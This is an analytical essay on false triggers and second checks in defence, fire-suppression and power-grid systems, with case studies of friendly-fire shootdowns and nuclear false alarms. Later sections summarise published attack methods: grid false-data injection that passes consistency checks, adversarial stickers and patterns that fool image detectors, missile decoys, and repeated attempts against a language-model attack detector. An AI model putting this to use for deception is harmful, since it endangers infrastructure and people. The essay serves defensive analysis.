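*Review of Foam Fire Suppression System Discharges in Aircraft Hangars* (Milke, Behera and colleagues, 2019) covers 174 reports of foam releases from 2004 to 2019, 37 with a fire and 137 without. The average damage was about $745,000 for an accidental release and $740,000 for a fire. On those figures, foam has to save at least $2.8 million in each fire to make up for the accidents. Most of the damage estimates leave out foam cleanup, which would raise that figure.

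Milke, Brondum and colleagues (2021), in a second report with the same title, found an even higher share of foam releases without a fire at airlines and the US military. NATA, the trade association for aviation businesses, gives their count as 242 out of 245. If each of those 242 releases again cost $745,000, foam would need to save about $60 million per real fire to break even. It might save that much in a hangar full of airliners, but probably not in every fire.

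Neither count comes from a random sample. The 2019 data came mostly from insurers and aviation businesses, and NATA, which supported the research, was campaigning to relax the rules. Global Aerospace, an aviation insurer, reports in *Pros and Cons of Hangar Foam Fire Suppression Systems* that it found no claim in which foam had been intentionally released on a fuel-spill fire, and that one accident in 2018 cost more than $25 million. This evidence is only partly independent, because the company says in *Recent Developments* that it gave the Maryland researchers some of its claims data.

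The stronger argument against foam is that the fires it is meant to fight seem to be very rare in hangars. Milke and colleagues found only one fire in pooled fuel, and the foam did not discharge. They also write that none of the 147 aviation fuel spills in a Coast Guard database for the first ten months of 2019 happened in a hangar, but their own table lists six that happened in a hangar during maintenance or defuelling, so spills do occur there even if they seldom catch fire.

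Better detection would prevent only some of the accidents. The most common cause in the 2019 study was a failure of the suppression system itself, which no detection threshold can correct. *Aircraft Hangar High Expansion Foam Incident*, published by the Society of Fire Protection Engineers, describes a case in which a test valve on a sprinkler pipe froze and burst. The escaping water set off a switch meant to detect water flowing to an open sprinkler, and the switch released the foam. Requiring a second trigger from a flame detector would probably have prevented that release, but it would not help if the control panel that receives the detectors' signals failed.

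The US Navy explored a weaker response after accidental releases from overhead foam systems damaged aircraft. This design would keep foam near the floor but replace the overhead foam with water sprinklers whose heads open individually when heated, so a faulty head would wet only the area beneath it.

Before 2022, American codes let some operators store visiting aircraft without foam if they had separate repair facilities on site. The 2022 edition of NFPA 409 gave owners more alternatives to foam, including floors that drain away spilled fuel. Such a floor removes most of the fuel before a large fire can develop, and it doesn't harm the aircraft when there is no fire.

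### When mistakes stay expensive

A Patriot crew can abort an interceptor until impact, so they could launch on weak evidence and use the flight time to check the target. If they abort in time, the mistake wastes an expensive missile instead of destroying an aircraft and killing its crew. But the flight may last less than a minute, and the crew has to notice the error while watching everything else. On 2 April 2003, nobody aborted the Patriot interceptor that killed an American pilot.

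A weak first response can also fail against a real threat. Suppose a missed threat causes 100 units of harm. A strong response prevents all of that harm but causes 100 units when mistaken, while a weak one prevents 60% of it and causes 5 units when mistaken. The weak response is better than doing nothing once the probability of a real threat exceeds about 8%, and the strong response is better than the weak one above about 70%. At 90%, the expected harm is 36.5 units with the weak response and 10 with the strong one. A system that starts with the weak response therefore needs a rule for when to skip it, or enough time to escalate if it fails.

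Small harms can also accumulate. Twenty mistakes that each do 5 units of harm are as damaging as one missed threat that does 100, and an adversary may provoke them to use up the responder's supplies. The threshold rule accounts for repetition only if every mistake does the same harm, which is often untrue. A household may manage one evening without power but lose its food, or run out of batteries for medical equipment, after several outages in a week. About 20,000 PG&E customers had at least five outages on fast-trip lines in each of the three years to 2024. Foam releases also leave a lasting residue. Many of the foams contain fluorinated chemicals, and Milke and colleagues cite evidence that one breakdown product of these chemicals has a half-life of at least ten years.

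Mistakes that happen at the same time can do more harm than the same number spread over a year. One generator that disconnects needlessly for a few minutes does little harm on a strong grid. In April 2025, enough generators in Spain disconnected within seconds to help cause a blackout across Spain and Portugal.

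## Whether people catch false triggers in the time available

A human check is useful only if people approve real threats more often than false triggers. An operator who approves 95% of both adds delay but no information. In 2003, Patriot crews let two false triggers through. Other cases show more clearly why people miss false triggers, and in a few cases people caught them.

### Iran Air Flight 655

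On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew believed the airliner was an F-14 fighter diving to attack.

The ship's radar had tracked the airliner correctly. US Navy investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the recorded data that it was climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian IFF code. One operator nevertheless reported a military code, probably because he had left his equipment set to receive replies from around Bandar Abbas airport, where a military aircraft was on the ground. Other crew members then reported that the airliner was descending. The investigators attributed this to stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew unconsciously distorted the data to fit what they expected.

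Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He let the aircraft come closer than his planned firing distance while the ship sent radio warnings, mostly on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. The extra time did little good because his information still came from the same few people, one of whom had looked for the flight in a timetable and missed it.

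A better display might have prevented the error without adding any delay. Operators had to compare successive altitude readings on a small screen to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. A second opinion was also available from the captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was tracking the same aircraft. He judged that it was no threat, partly because of its course and because it was not using a fighter's radar. He later said he had assumed that the more advanced cruiser's crew knew something he didn't.

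### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence crew near Tehran fired two missiles at a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Iran's air defence crews expected retaliation, but the authorities had left the airspace open to airliners.

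According to the 2021 final report of Iran's accident investigators, the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it with north. Its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport appeared to be approaching from another direction. The operator took it for a cruise missile. He tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He was not allowed to fire without permission, but he fired less than a minute after detecting the aircraft. The general in charge of the force said the operator had only ten seconds to decide.

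Iran had two human checks, the operator's judgement and his commander's, but the failed radio link removed the second. A launcher that physically could not fire without a signal from the command centre would have enforced the need for the commander's approval, but it would have been useless against a real cruise missile whenever the link failed. Closing the airspace would have protected the airliner without weakening the defence.

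Most of this account comes from the state that fired the missiles. A Canadian government forensic team reviewed the evidence available outside Iran. It found no sign that anyone had planned the attack, and it held Iran's authorities responsible for the conditions that allowed it.

### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile hit one jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The ship's crew had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the investigation the Navy released in December 2025.

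Such missiles were a real danger that night. An American official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* said that the carrier's group had shot down two of them, along with two attack drones. But the Gettysburg's crew could not reliably tell a missile from a friendly jet. The ship's IFF equipment and Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been failing intermittently. A helicopter landing had forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before the shots, and the radar plane overhead also had faults.

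The people on watch did not know that the IFF was failing. How strongly a missing reply suggests a hostile aircraft depends on how well the equipment works. Suppose that a track is 10% likely to be hostile before the query and that hostile aircraft never reply. If working equipment gets a reply from 98% of friendly aircraft, silence raises the probability to about 85%. If faulty equipment gets a reply from only half of them, silence raises it to about 18%. A crew that does not know about the fault will be far too confident that the track is hostile.

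The crew was also wrong about who was in the air. Air Force Times reports that observers on the Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had landed, and that the ship's crew had the two jets labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly". The captain had been surprised to learn that evening that jets from the day's strike on Yemen had switched to defending the ships. The Gettysburg ran the group's air defence, but its crew had missed the planning for the strike, and the ship had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

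Other people noticed the error quickly. At 11:25 p.m. UTC, a lawyer on the carrier group's staff saw friendly markings on what the crew had identified as a cruise missile. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But for almost five minutes, the officer running the watch gave no order to cancel an engagement or cease fire. The ship had fired both missiles by 11:26, so only an almost immediate order could have stopped the second missile. A slower order would still have protected a third Super Hornet, which the Gettysburg targeted but did not fire on.

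The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given "the totality of information available" to him. They also blamed the faulty equipment, the watch team's poor proficiency and the group's lack of training together. An up-to-date list of aircraft still in the air, or a warning that the IFF could not be trusted, might have saved the jets. After finding that the IFF problem affected other ships too, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the combat system.

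### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, during Iranian attacks early in the war between Iran and the United States, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, blamed Kuwaiti air defences and announced an investigation in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026).

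The investigation's findings do not appear to be public, so there seems to be no official account of what the sensors showed, what the shooter believed or how long they had to decide. In late September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* that the reasons for the misidentification were still not fully clear. An October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) cites only CENTCOM's original report of friendly fire.

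The Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three aircraft shortly after Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace. The Journal cited three unnamed people familiar with the first reports of the incident, and TWZ, which relayed the story, could not confirm it. *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) describes an unverified video in which the F/A-18 and one of the F-15Es are within visual range of each other.

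If those reports are right, the pilot could check his targets by eye, which the Gettysburg's crew could not. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that Western procedures require a pilot to identify an aircraft by sight if other methods fail. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that a ground controller might have primed the Kuwaiti pilot to see an enemy, though he found even that hard to believe. Newdick thinks it highly improbable that anyone would make the same mistake three times, but a pilot who has decided that a formation is hostile may fire at every aircraft in it on that one judgement.

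Pilots have misidentified aircraft even after looking at them. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots visually inspected two US Army Black Hawks over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing 26 people.

Another such case may have occurred in the Iran war on 4 December 2026, when an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM's preliminary finding is that another American aircraft had targeted the jet (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). An unnamed official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on it (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The investigation has just begun.

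### False warnings of nuclear attack

The best-known cases of people catching false triggers in time come from nuclear missile warning. On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a large Soviet attack got into the live computers of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. Screens at several command posts showed incoming missiles. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Within about six minutes, officers had checked with the satellites and radars that would have detected a real attack and found that none had.

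On 3 June 1980 the screens at the headquarters of the American bomber force showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. The duty officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. A failed computer chip had been putting false numbers into the messages that NORAD's computers sent to other command posts. The same chip caused a second false alarm three days later.

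In both years the fault was between the sensors and the screens, so calling someone closer to the sensors bypassed it. Stanislav Petrov had a harder problem on 26 September 1983, because the false trigger came from the sensor itself. He was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker that received early-warning satellite data when the system reported one American missile, then four more. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had probably set off a satellite's sensor. Soviet ground radars could have exposed the error, but only several minutes later, when real missiles would have risen above the horizon.

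Petrov reported the alarm as false before the radars could show whether missiles were coming. He told the Washington Post in 1999 that he didn't think anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and distrusted it. Still, he put his chance of being right at about 50%. His part in preventing a war is easy to exaggerate, because he could not launch anything himself and his superiors might have waited for the radars too. But if he had confirmed the attack, they would have had less time and more reason to believe it.

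### Time, other evidence and a reason to doubt

The table compares the cases whose circumstances are reasonably well known.

| Case | Time available or used | Other evidence | Reason to doubt the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | USS Sides, which nobody asked | Civilian code, climbing aircraft |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Under a minute | Command centre, out of contact | Airliners still flying |
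| Gettysburg, 2024 | About a minute between shots | List of jets in the air, out of date on the ship | Jets due back at the carrier |
| NORAD, 1979 | About 6 minutes | Satellites and radars | No sensor had detected a launch |
| NORAD, 1980 | A few minutes | NORAD's own screens and sensors | Command posts' screens disagreed |
| Petrov, 1983 | About 5 minutes | Ground radars, available too late | Only five missiles, new system |

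More time does not fully explain the successes, since Rogers had almost as long as Petrov. In 1979 and 1980 the officers used the time to check a source that the fault had not affected, while Rogers got more reports from people who had already made up their minds. In the terms used earlier for sensors, his crew's errors were highly correlated, so asking another crew member would have added little.

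The situation also made some false triggers easier to doubt. Nobody was attacking the United States in 1979 or 1980, but the crews who shot down friendly or civilian aircraft were under attack or expected to be, so a hostile track on their screens was plausible. A crew will therefore usually be worse at catching false triggers in wartime, when it gets most of them.

Waiting was also less dangerous for the missile-warning officers. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so five minutes of checking took a sixth of the flight time. But Rogers believed a fighter was about to attack his own ship. A commander in that position can know the evidence is weak and still prefer to shoot, because the danger of waiting lowers his threshold for firing, and training in identification would not change that threshold.

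### Experiments on following automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, 80 students monitored the instruments in a simple flight simulator, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the problems it failed to report, while students without it responded to 97% of them. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, the students who had it followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though the other instruments contradicted it.

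Experienced professionals are better at catching false suggestions, but they still miss many. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced were right 20% of the time when it was wrong. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had been trained to use AI diagnosed fictional patients with the help of a language model. Deliberate errors in half of the model's recommendations lowered the doctors' scores by about 14 percentage points.

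Two experiments that Colin Holbrook and colleagues published in 2024 come closer to a decision to fire. Participants briefly saw images marked as allies or enemies, then had to identify an unmarked image from memory and decide whether a drone should fire a missile at it. After they made an initial judgement, a robot gave its opinion, which was in fact random. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment (135 people) and 67% of the time in the second (423 people). Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing. Having people make their own judgement first is therefore not enough of a precaution when their evidence is weak.

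It is less clear that time pressure makes people follow bad advice more often. In a 2025 study by Emely Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 7% of cases, the experts abandoned a correct first estimate after receiving wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The experts could see the tissue, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory, which may be why the experts resisted wrong advice better. These results may not carry over to missile defence, because neither group believed they were under attack.

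The rarity of false triggers is probably a bigger problem. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. People get used to giving the common answer, so an operator who sees almost only real triggers will tend to approve the occasional false one. The same habit will tend to make operators dismiss a real trigger when nearly all the others are false. A very accurate system can therefore make its operator worse at catching false triggers, unless trainers mix in enough of them to keep the operator looking.

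Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied who is most prone to automation bias. In their survey experiment, published in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries classified aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. This suggests that a short introductory course could make operators rely on AI too much. But the participants were members of the public, and a trained crew may behave differently.

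A second person is a weaker safeguard than one might expect. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues with 144 students, pairs who shared the monitoring made about as many errors as people working alone. In a 1998 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, professional pilots shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning. About two-thirds later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared, just as the crew of the Vincennes reported a descent that never happened.

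### What the public record leaves out

These shootdowns are a poor guide to how often people fail to catch false triggers, because the ones they catch seldom become public. Suppose operators receive 100 false triggers, reject 95 and approve five. If inquiries publish all five failures and one of the successes, the error rate among the public cases is five in six, or 83%, while the real rate is 5%.

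Some correct decisions are known only because a mistake was made in the same incident. The Sides captain's judgement became public because the Vincennes fired, and the Navy's report mentions the third Super Hornet because the Gettysburg had already shot at two others. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times by then, according to Air Force Times, but there is no public count of the friendly aircraft that crews examined and correctly left alone.

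A 1980 US Senate report is a rare exception, counting 151 false alarms in the missile-warning system over 18 months. Commanders raised the readiness of bombers and missiles in response to four of them, but none of the 151 led to a launch. This is much better evidence than the story of one officer, but it comes from peacetime and from a system with several layers of people and independent sensors.

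There is also little evidence about systems that act alone. When a person approves a shot, investigators can interview them and ask who was to blame. When an automatic system fires at empty sky, it may leave only a maintenance report. Comparing the number of published human errors with the number of published machine errors would therefore make automation look safer than it is.

An automatic launch in response to the false warnings of 1979, 1980 or 1983 could have started a nuclear war. The Vincennes case favours automation, since a simple rule against firing at a climbing aircraft with a civilian code would have spared the airliner. A hostile pilot could get around such a rule, though, by copying an airliner's behaviour.

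### When a person adds information

A person helps most when they have evidence that the machine did not use and that does not come through the same faulty channel. The officers who called NORAD had such evidence. An operator who sees only the machine's conclusion, or the same sensor reading on a second screen, usually lacks it. The person also needs to know which equipment is working. The Gettysburg's crew might have given much less weight to a missing IFF reply if someone had told them about the fault.

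The more harm a mistaken action would do, the fewer false triggers a person needs to catch for a check to be worthwhile. In the earlier illustration, a mistaken action counted as a loss of 20, and a quick check that let through 60% of false triggers was not worth its delay. If a mistaken action counts as a loss of 100, the same as a missed threat, for example because it would kill as many people, that check reduces the expected loss from 50 to about 37. With a loss that high, a human check can be worthwhile even if people catch only one false trigger in five. This supports human approval for shooting at aircraft more than for dropping water on a fire, provided the delay is short.

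That proviso is becoming harder to meet. At the September 2026 hearing that Oliverio describes, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control as AI shortens the time available to intervene. A person with ten seconds to decide and no radio contact, the situation the Iranian general described, can do little more than accept or reject what the screen shows. People can make more useful decisions earlier, when they have time to close the airspace, check the launcher's alignment and tell the crew which friendly aircraft are still out.

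## Whether a second check survives an adversary who fakes signals

A second check works against accidents because the same accident seldom fools two different sensors. An adversary can search for the rare signal that fools both, or break into equipment that both sensors share. The check then adds delay but little protection. A second check protects better against an adversary if fooling the second sensor requires separate access or a real object that is expensive to make.

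### From accident to deception

When the earlier pair of detectors had independent errors and both had to respond, 100,000 events with 100 real threats among them produced about 90 correct alarms and 40 false ones, so an alarm was 69% likely to be real.

Suppose an adversary adds 100 spoofed triggers, each with a 90% chance of fooling both detectors together. They cause 90 more false alarms, and the probability that an alarm is real falls to 41%. With 1,000 spoofed triggers, it falls to 9%. Requiring a third detector to respond helps little if the same forgeries fool it. The third detector removes nearly all the accidental false alarms, but with 100 spoofed triggers an alarm is still only 49% likely to be real, and the system misses 14% of real threats instead of 10%.

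Records of past errors don't show how often an adversary could fool two detectors at once. Engineers can use them to estimate how often dust, heat and wiring faults make both detectors err together, but nobody chose those events for their effect on the detectors, as an adversary would choose a fake signal.

A check can still be useful when some triggers are forged. In the earlier illustration, a quick check stopped being worth its delay once it passed more than 27.5% of false triggers. If it passes 5% of accidental false triggers and 90% of forged ones, it reaches that threshold when about 26% of false triggers are forged. If a mistaken action does as much harm as a missed threat, the check remains worthwhile until about 95% of false triggers are forged.

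### Faking a threat and hiding one

An adversary may want a responder to act when there is no threat, or to do nothing during a real attack. A voting rule that makes one harder can make the other easier. If any k of n sensors can trigger the response, an adversary has to control k of them to fake a threat and n − k + 1 to hide one. The percentages below assume that an intruder has a 30% chance of gaining control of each sensor, independent of the others.

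| Rule | Sensors needed to fake a threat | Chance of success | Sensors needed to hide a threat | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 1 | 51% | 2 | 9% |
| Both of two | 2 | 9% | 1 | 51% |
| Two of three | 2 | 22% | 2 | 22% |

If one password opens every sensor, all of these chances become 30% and the voting rule makes no difference.

Hidden threats can weaken the case for a second check more than the faked threats its supporters usually have in mind. In the quick-check illustration, a missed threat does five times as much harm as a mistaken action. If an adversary hides one real threat in 19 from the second sensor, the check is no better than acting at once.

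Whether it is easier to hide an attack or fake one depends on the sensor. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses both deceptions while considering how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One speculative idea is an "active shield", a weapon that could fire only after detecting an attack. An enemy planning to strike would want to hide the attack from it. Another idea is a mechanism that would lock or destroy some of a country's own key assets if that country struck first. With this mechanism, an enemy would gain by faking evidence of a first strike.

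Patell and Guest suggest that hiding a message may be easier than faking one, because an enemy can often block a message by jamming, whereas a forged message has to pass authentication, a test that uses a secret key to show who sent it. For physical sensors such as radars and seismometers, they suggest that faking may be easier, because hiding a real event means suppressing every trace of it. They make this argument briefly in a footnote, without experiments, but it fits the responders discussed so far. For example, it is easier to produce heat with a barbecue than to stop a wildfire from giving off heat.

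An adversary can also fake a threat by jamming if the responder treats a missing message as a sign of danger. For example, blocking a friendly aircraft's IFF reply makes the aircraft look more hostile. Jamming can instead hide a real threat if the responder takes a missing message to mean safety.

### Warheads among balloons

The oldest public dispute about an adversary who fools several sensors at once is over missile defence. A missile fired from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. Its warhead would coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes of that flight, and this is when the American Ground-based Midcourse Defense system tries to hit it. Each interceptor carries a kill vehicle that steers itself into the warhead and destroys it by impact.

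Spent rocket parts and any decoys coast along with the warhead. Gravity accelerates light and heavy objects equally, and above the atmosphere there is almost no air to slow the light ones, so a balloon released at the warhead's speed follows the same path. Drag separates them only below about 100 km, where it slows a 1-kilogram balloon 500 times as quickly as a 500-kilogram warhead of the same size and shape. By then less than a minute remains before impact, which is too late for an interceptor designed to work in space.

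Until that point the defenders have to look for other differences.

| Feature | Why a warhead might stand out | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | A heavy object warms and cools more slowly than a thin balloon | The attacker can release decoys with a range of temperatures |
| Radar echo | Its shape and size affect the echo | The attacker can vary the decoys' shapes or put the warhead in a balloon too |
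| Motion | Its weight makes it spin or wobble differently | Some decoys can spin or wobble as well |

Radar and infrared sensors rely on different physics, so their accidental errors should be fairly independent. That independence helps little if an attacker has made decoys and real targets hard to tell apart on both sensors.

Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues (2000) argued in *Countermeasures* that any country able to build a long-range missile could also defeat the planned American defence. Using only public information, these physicists and engineers examined three methods. An attacker could divide a chemical or biological weapon into many small warheads, hide a nuclear warhead in one of many balloons so that the empty ones served as false targets, or cool the warhead's outer cover so that infrared sensors could not detect it in time.

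The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) similarly concludes that no system developed so far has been effective in tests against realistic intercontinental threats, and that American capabilities will probably stay low for 15 years. The kill vehicle's infrared sensor detects the objects as points of light about a minute before impact and cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds. The United States also has fewer high-resolution radars than Sessler and colleagues assumed.

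Firing more interceptors helps only if their errors are independent. In 20 tests since 1999, interceptors destroyed 11 targets, or 55%. If that rate held in war and interceptors failed independently, four fired at one object would destroy it 96% of the time. But if the defenders could not tell a warhead from four balloons and fired all four interceptors at one of the five objects, chosen at random, their chance of destroying the warhead would be only 19%. Firing four at every object would use 20 of the 44 interceptors on a single missile.

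The Missile Defense Agency, which develops the system, disputes the critics' verdict. When the first edition of the physicists' report came out in 2022, the agency cited recent test successes and a favourable report from the Pentagon's testers, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The agency has since completed a large radar in Alaska, which the Space Force accepted for use in December 2025. USSF Combat Forces Command's *Combat Forces Command Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) operational acceptance* describes the radar as designed to distinguish lethal objects from harmless ones in a crowded space.

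There is little public evidence that the Long Range Discrimination Radar can tell warheads from decoys. After a test in June 2025, Hair (2025) reported for the US Missile Defense Agency, in *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)*, that the radar had "acquired, tracked and reported" a target resembling an intercontinental missile. The interception was simulated, and Hair's account mentions no decoys. Lockheed Martin, which makes the radar, states in *An American Shield* (2025) that it also "discriminated" the target.

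The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, says in *Missile Defense System (MDS)* that the defence has demonstrated that it can stop a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures". The American Physical Society accepts that it may have some capability against such an attack. The disagreement is over whether an enemy's decoys would be that simple. American intelligence predicted in 1999 that new missile powers would probably have balloons and similar devices by the time they flight-tested long-range missiles. North Korea has since shown that it can deliberately break up a rocket stage, which could surround a warhead with debris that gives a radar echo similar to the warhead's.

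But decoys can fail too, and a country that can build a missile may not get its balloons to work on the first attempt. Some decoys might need a flight test, which foreign radars could observe, though the American Physical Society thinks a country could test a balloon that encloses a warhead on the ground without being observed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon, thought in 2010 that an attacker with enough time, money and expertise could field decoys that the defence could not counter at a reasonable cost. The panel also wrote that "much remains to be learned" about how practical such decoys were. So although the physics favours the attacker, it is unclear how soon a particular country could exploit it.

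### False measurements on the grid

An adversary can forge data on the power grid without building a decoy. Control centres collect readings from meters across the network and use them to estimate its state, mainly the voltage at each junction. There are more meters than the calculation needs, so the software can check them against each other. Suppose a junction receives 100 megawatts on one line and sends out 60 and 40 on two others. If the meter on the 60-megawatt line wrongly reads 80, more power seems to leave the junction than enters it, and the software can flag the error.

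In a common simplified model, z is the list of readings, x̂ is the estimated state, and H is a table of coefficients that converts a state into the readings it should produce. The software raises an alarm if

‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

The left-hand side measures the overall mismatch between the readings and the estimate, and τ is the largest mismatch that engineers accept as ordinary meter error.

Liu, Ning and Reiter pointed out in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009) that this check catches only readings that disagree with each other. If the false readings together fit another possible state of the network, the estimate moves to that state and the mismatch does not grow. At the junction, readings of 100, 80 and 20 balance, although two of them are wrong.

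In a longer version with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) simulated such forgeries on standard test networks. The largest had 300 junctions and 1,122 meters. In most cases, an attacker who controlled 10 of those meters could introduce a chosen error into one part of the estimate. The attacker would also need to know the network's current layout, which changes often, and many of the meters are in guarded substations. The simplified model is less accurate for large networks, and experienced operators might notice that something was wrong. A utility could block these forgeries by securing enough meters to determine the network's state on their own, but the 300-junction network would need about 300 secured meters, more than a quarter of the total.

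A false estimate misleads operators and does not trip a relay directly, but it could still weaken a responder's checks. Bernabeu's adaptive voting scheme uses distant measurements to decide whether one relay can trip a line alone or two must agree. If forged data made a stressed network look safe, the scheme would drop the second check before any fault occurred.

Mishchenko, Oleinikova and Erdődi (2026), in *Resilience of IEC 61850 Sampled Values-Based Protection Systems*, connected industrial relays to a simulated grid over a real communication network and falsified the measurements. The false data made relays trip without a fault, concealed real faults and blocked protection. Earlier studies mostly altered one quantity at a time, but this study changed several together so that they stayed physically consistent. Such forgeries may evade defences that look for measurements no real fault could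 produce, although nobody seems to have tested this. The attacks required access to the substation's network.

*Large Language Models for Detecting Cyberattacks on Smart Grid Protective Relays* reports that small language models trained on transformer relays' measurements caught up to 97.62% of attacks and misclassified no real faults. If each attempt had the same 2.38% chance of getting through, an intruder who could keep trying would have about a 50% chance of at least one success after 29 attempts. An intruder who learned from failures might need fewer, though each failure would also give the utility a chance to discover the break-in.

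These results come from simulations and laboratories. In the best-known attacks on a working grid, in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, intruders got into the control systems and opened circuit breakers directly. They did not have to fake a fault, so a second check on the measurements would not have stopped them. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, did forge measurements, but to hide a real threat rather than to fake one. It fed normal readings to the plant's monitoring system while the centrifuges ran outside their safe limits.

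### Learned detectors

It is harder to judge whether two checks are independent when both use software trained on examples. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that when a tiny change to an image fooled one neural network, it often fooled another, even one trained on different pictures. Two cameras from different manufacturers can therefore share a weakness that neither manufacturer knows about.

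Changes to physical objects can also fool such software. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed that a few stickers could make an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. In 2019, Simen Thys and colleagues printed a pattern that could hide the person holding it from software that detects people. Both teams fully knew how the software they attacked worked, which an outsider might not. The experiments are only indirect evidence about software that detects smoke or drones, and a printed pattern that fools an ordinary camera would probably not fool a thermal one.

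Defences against such images have often failed once someone studied them closely, so a defence that stops known attacks may not stop one designed to get around it. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, and broke six completely and one partly.

An adversary may also need to alter only a few sensors. *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen, 2025) models a robot that finds its way by coloured beacons. An adversary with a limited budget changes some of the colours to maximise the chance that the robot ends up at a decoy destination. The paper proves that finding the best changes is computationally hard in general, but it also gives a method for doing so, tested in simulation. The adversary in the model knows how the robot chooses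 its moves, so keeping a responder's rules secret has some value. A designer could run the same calculation to find which sensors most need protection.

Learned fault detectors for the grid have weaknesses even without an adversary. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026) criticises researchers for reporting overall accuracy and similar scores, which ignore the different consequences of false and missed trips. If one recording in 100 contains a fault, a detector that never trips is 99% accurate. *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection* (2026) notes that studies usually train and test a detector on data from the same locations. The detector may learn the peculiarities of one relay's measurements and do worse at another. A utility with only these scores cannot tell how well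 the detector would handle ordinary faults on its own lines, let alone forged ones.

### Drones with a false position

Forged satellite-navigation signals have already caused problems in real use. A receiver calculates its position from weak radio signals sent by satellites. Jamming blocks these signals with noise, so the receiver can no longer find its position. Spoofing replaces them with stronger counterfeits, so the receiver keeps operating normally but calculates the wrong position.

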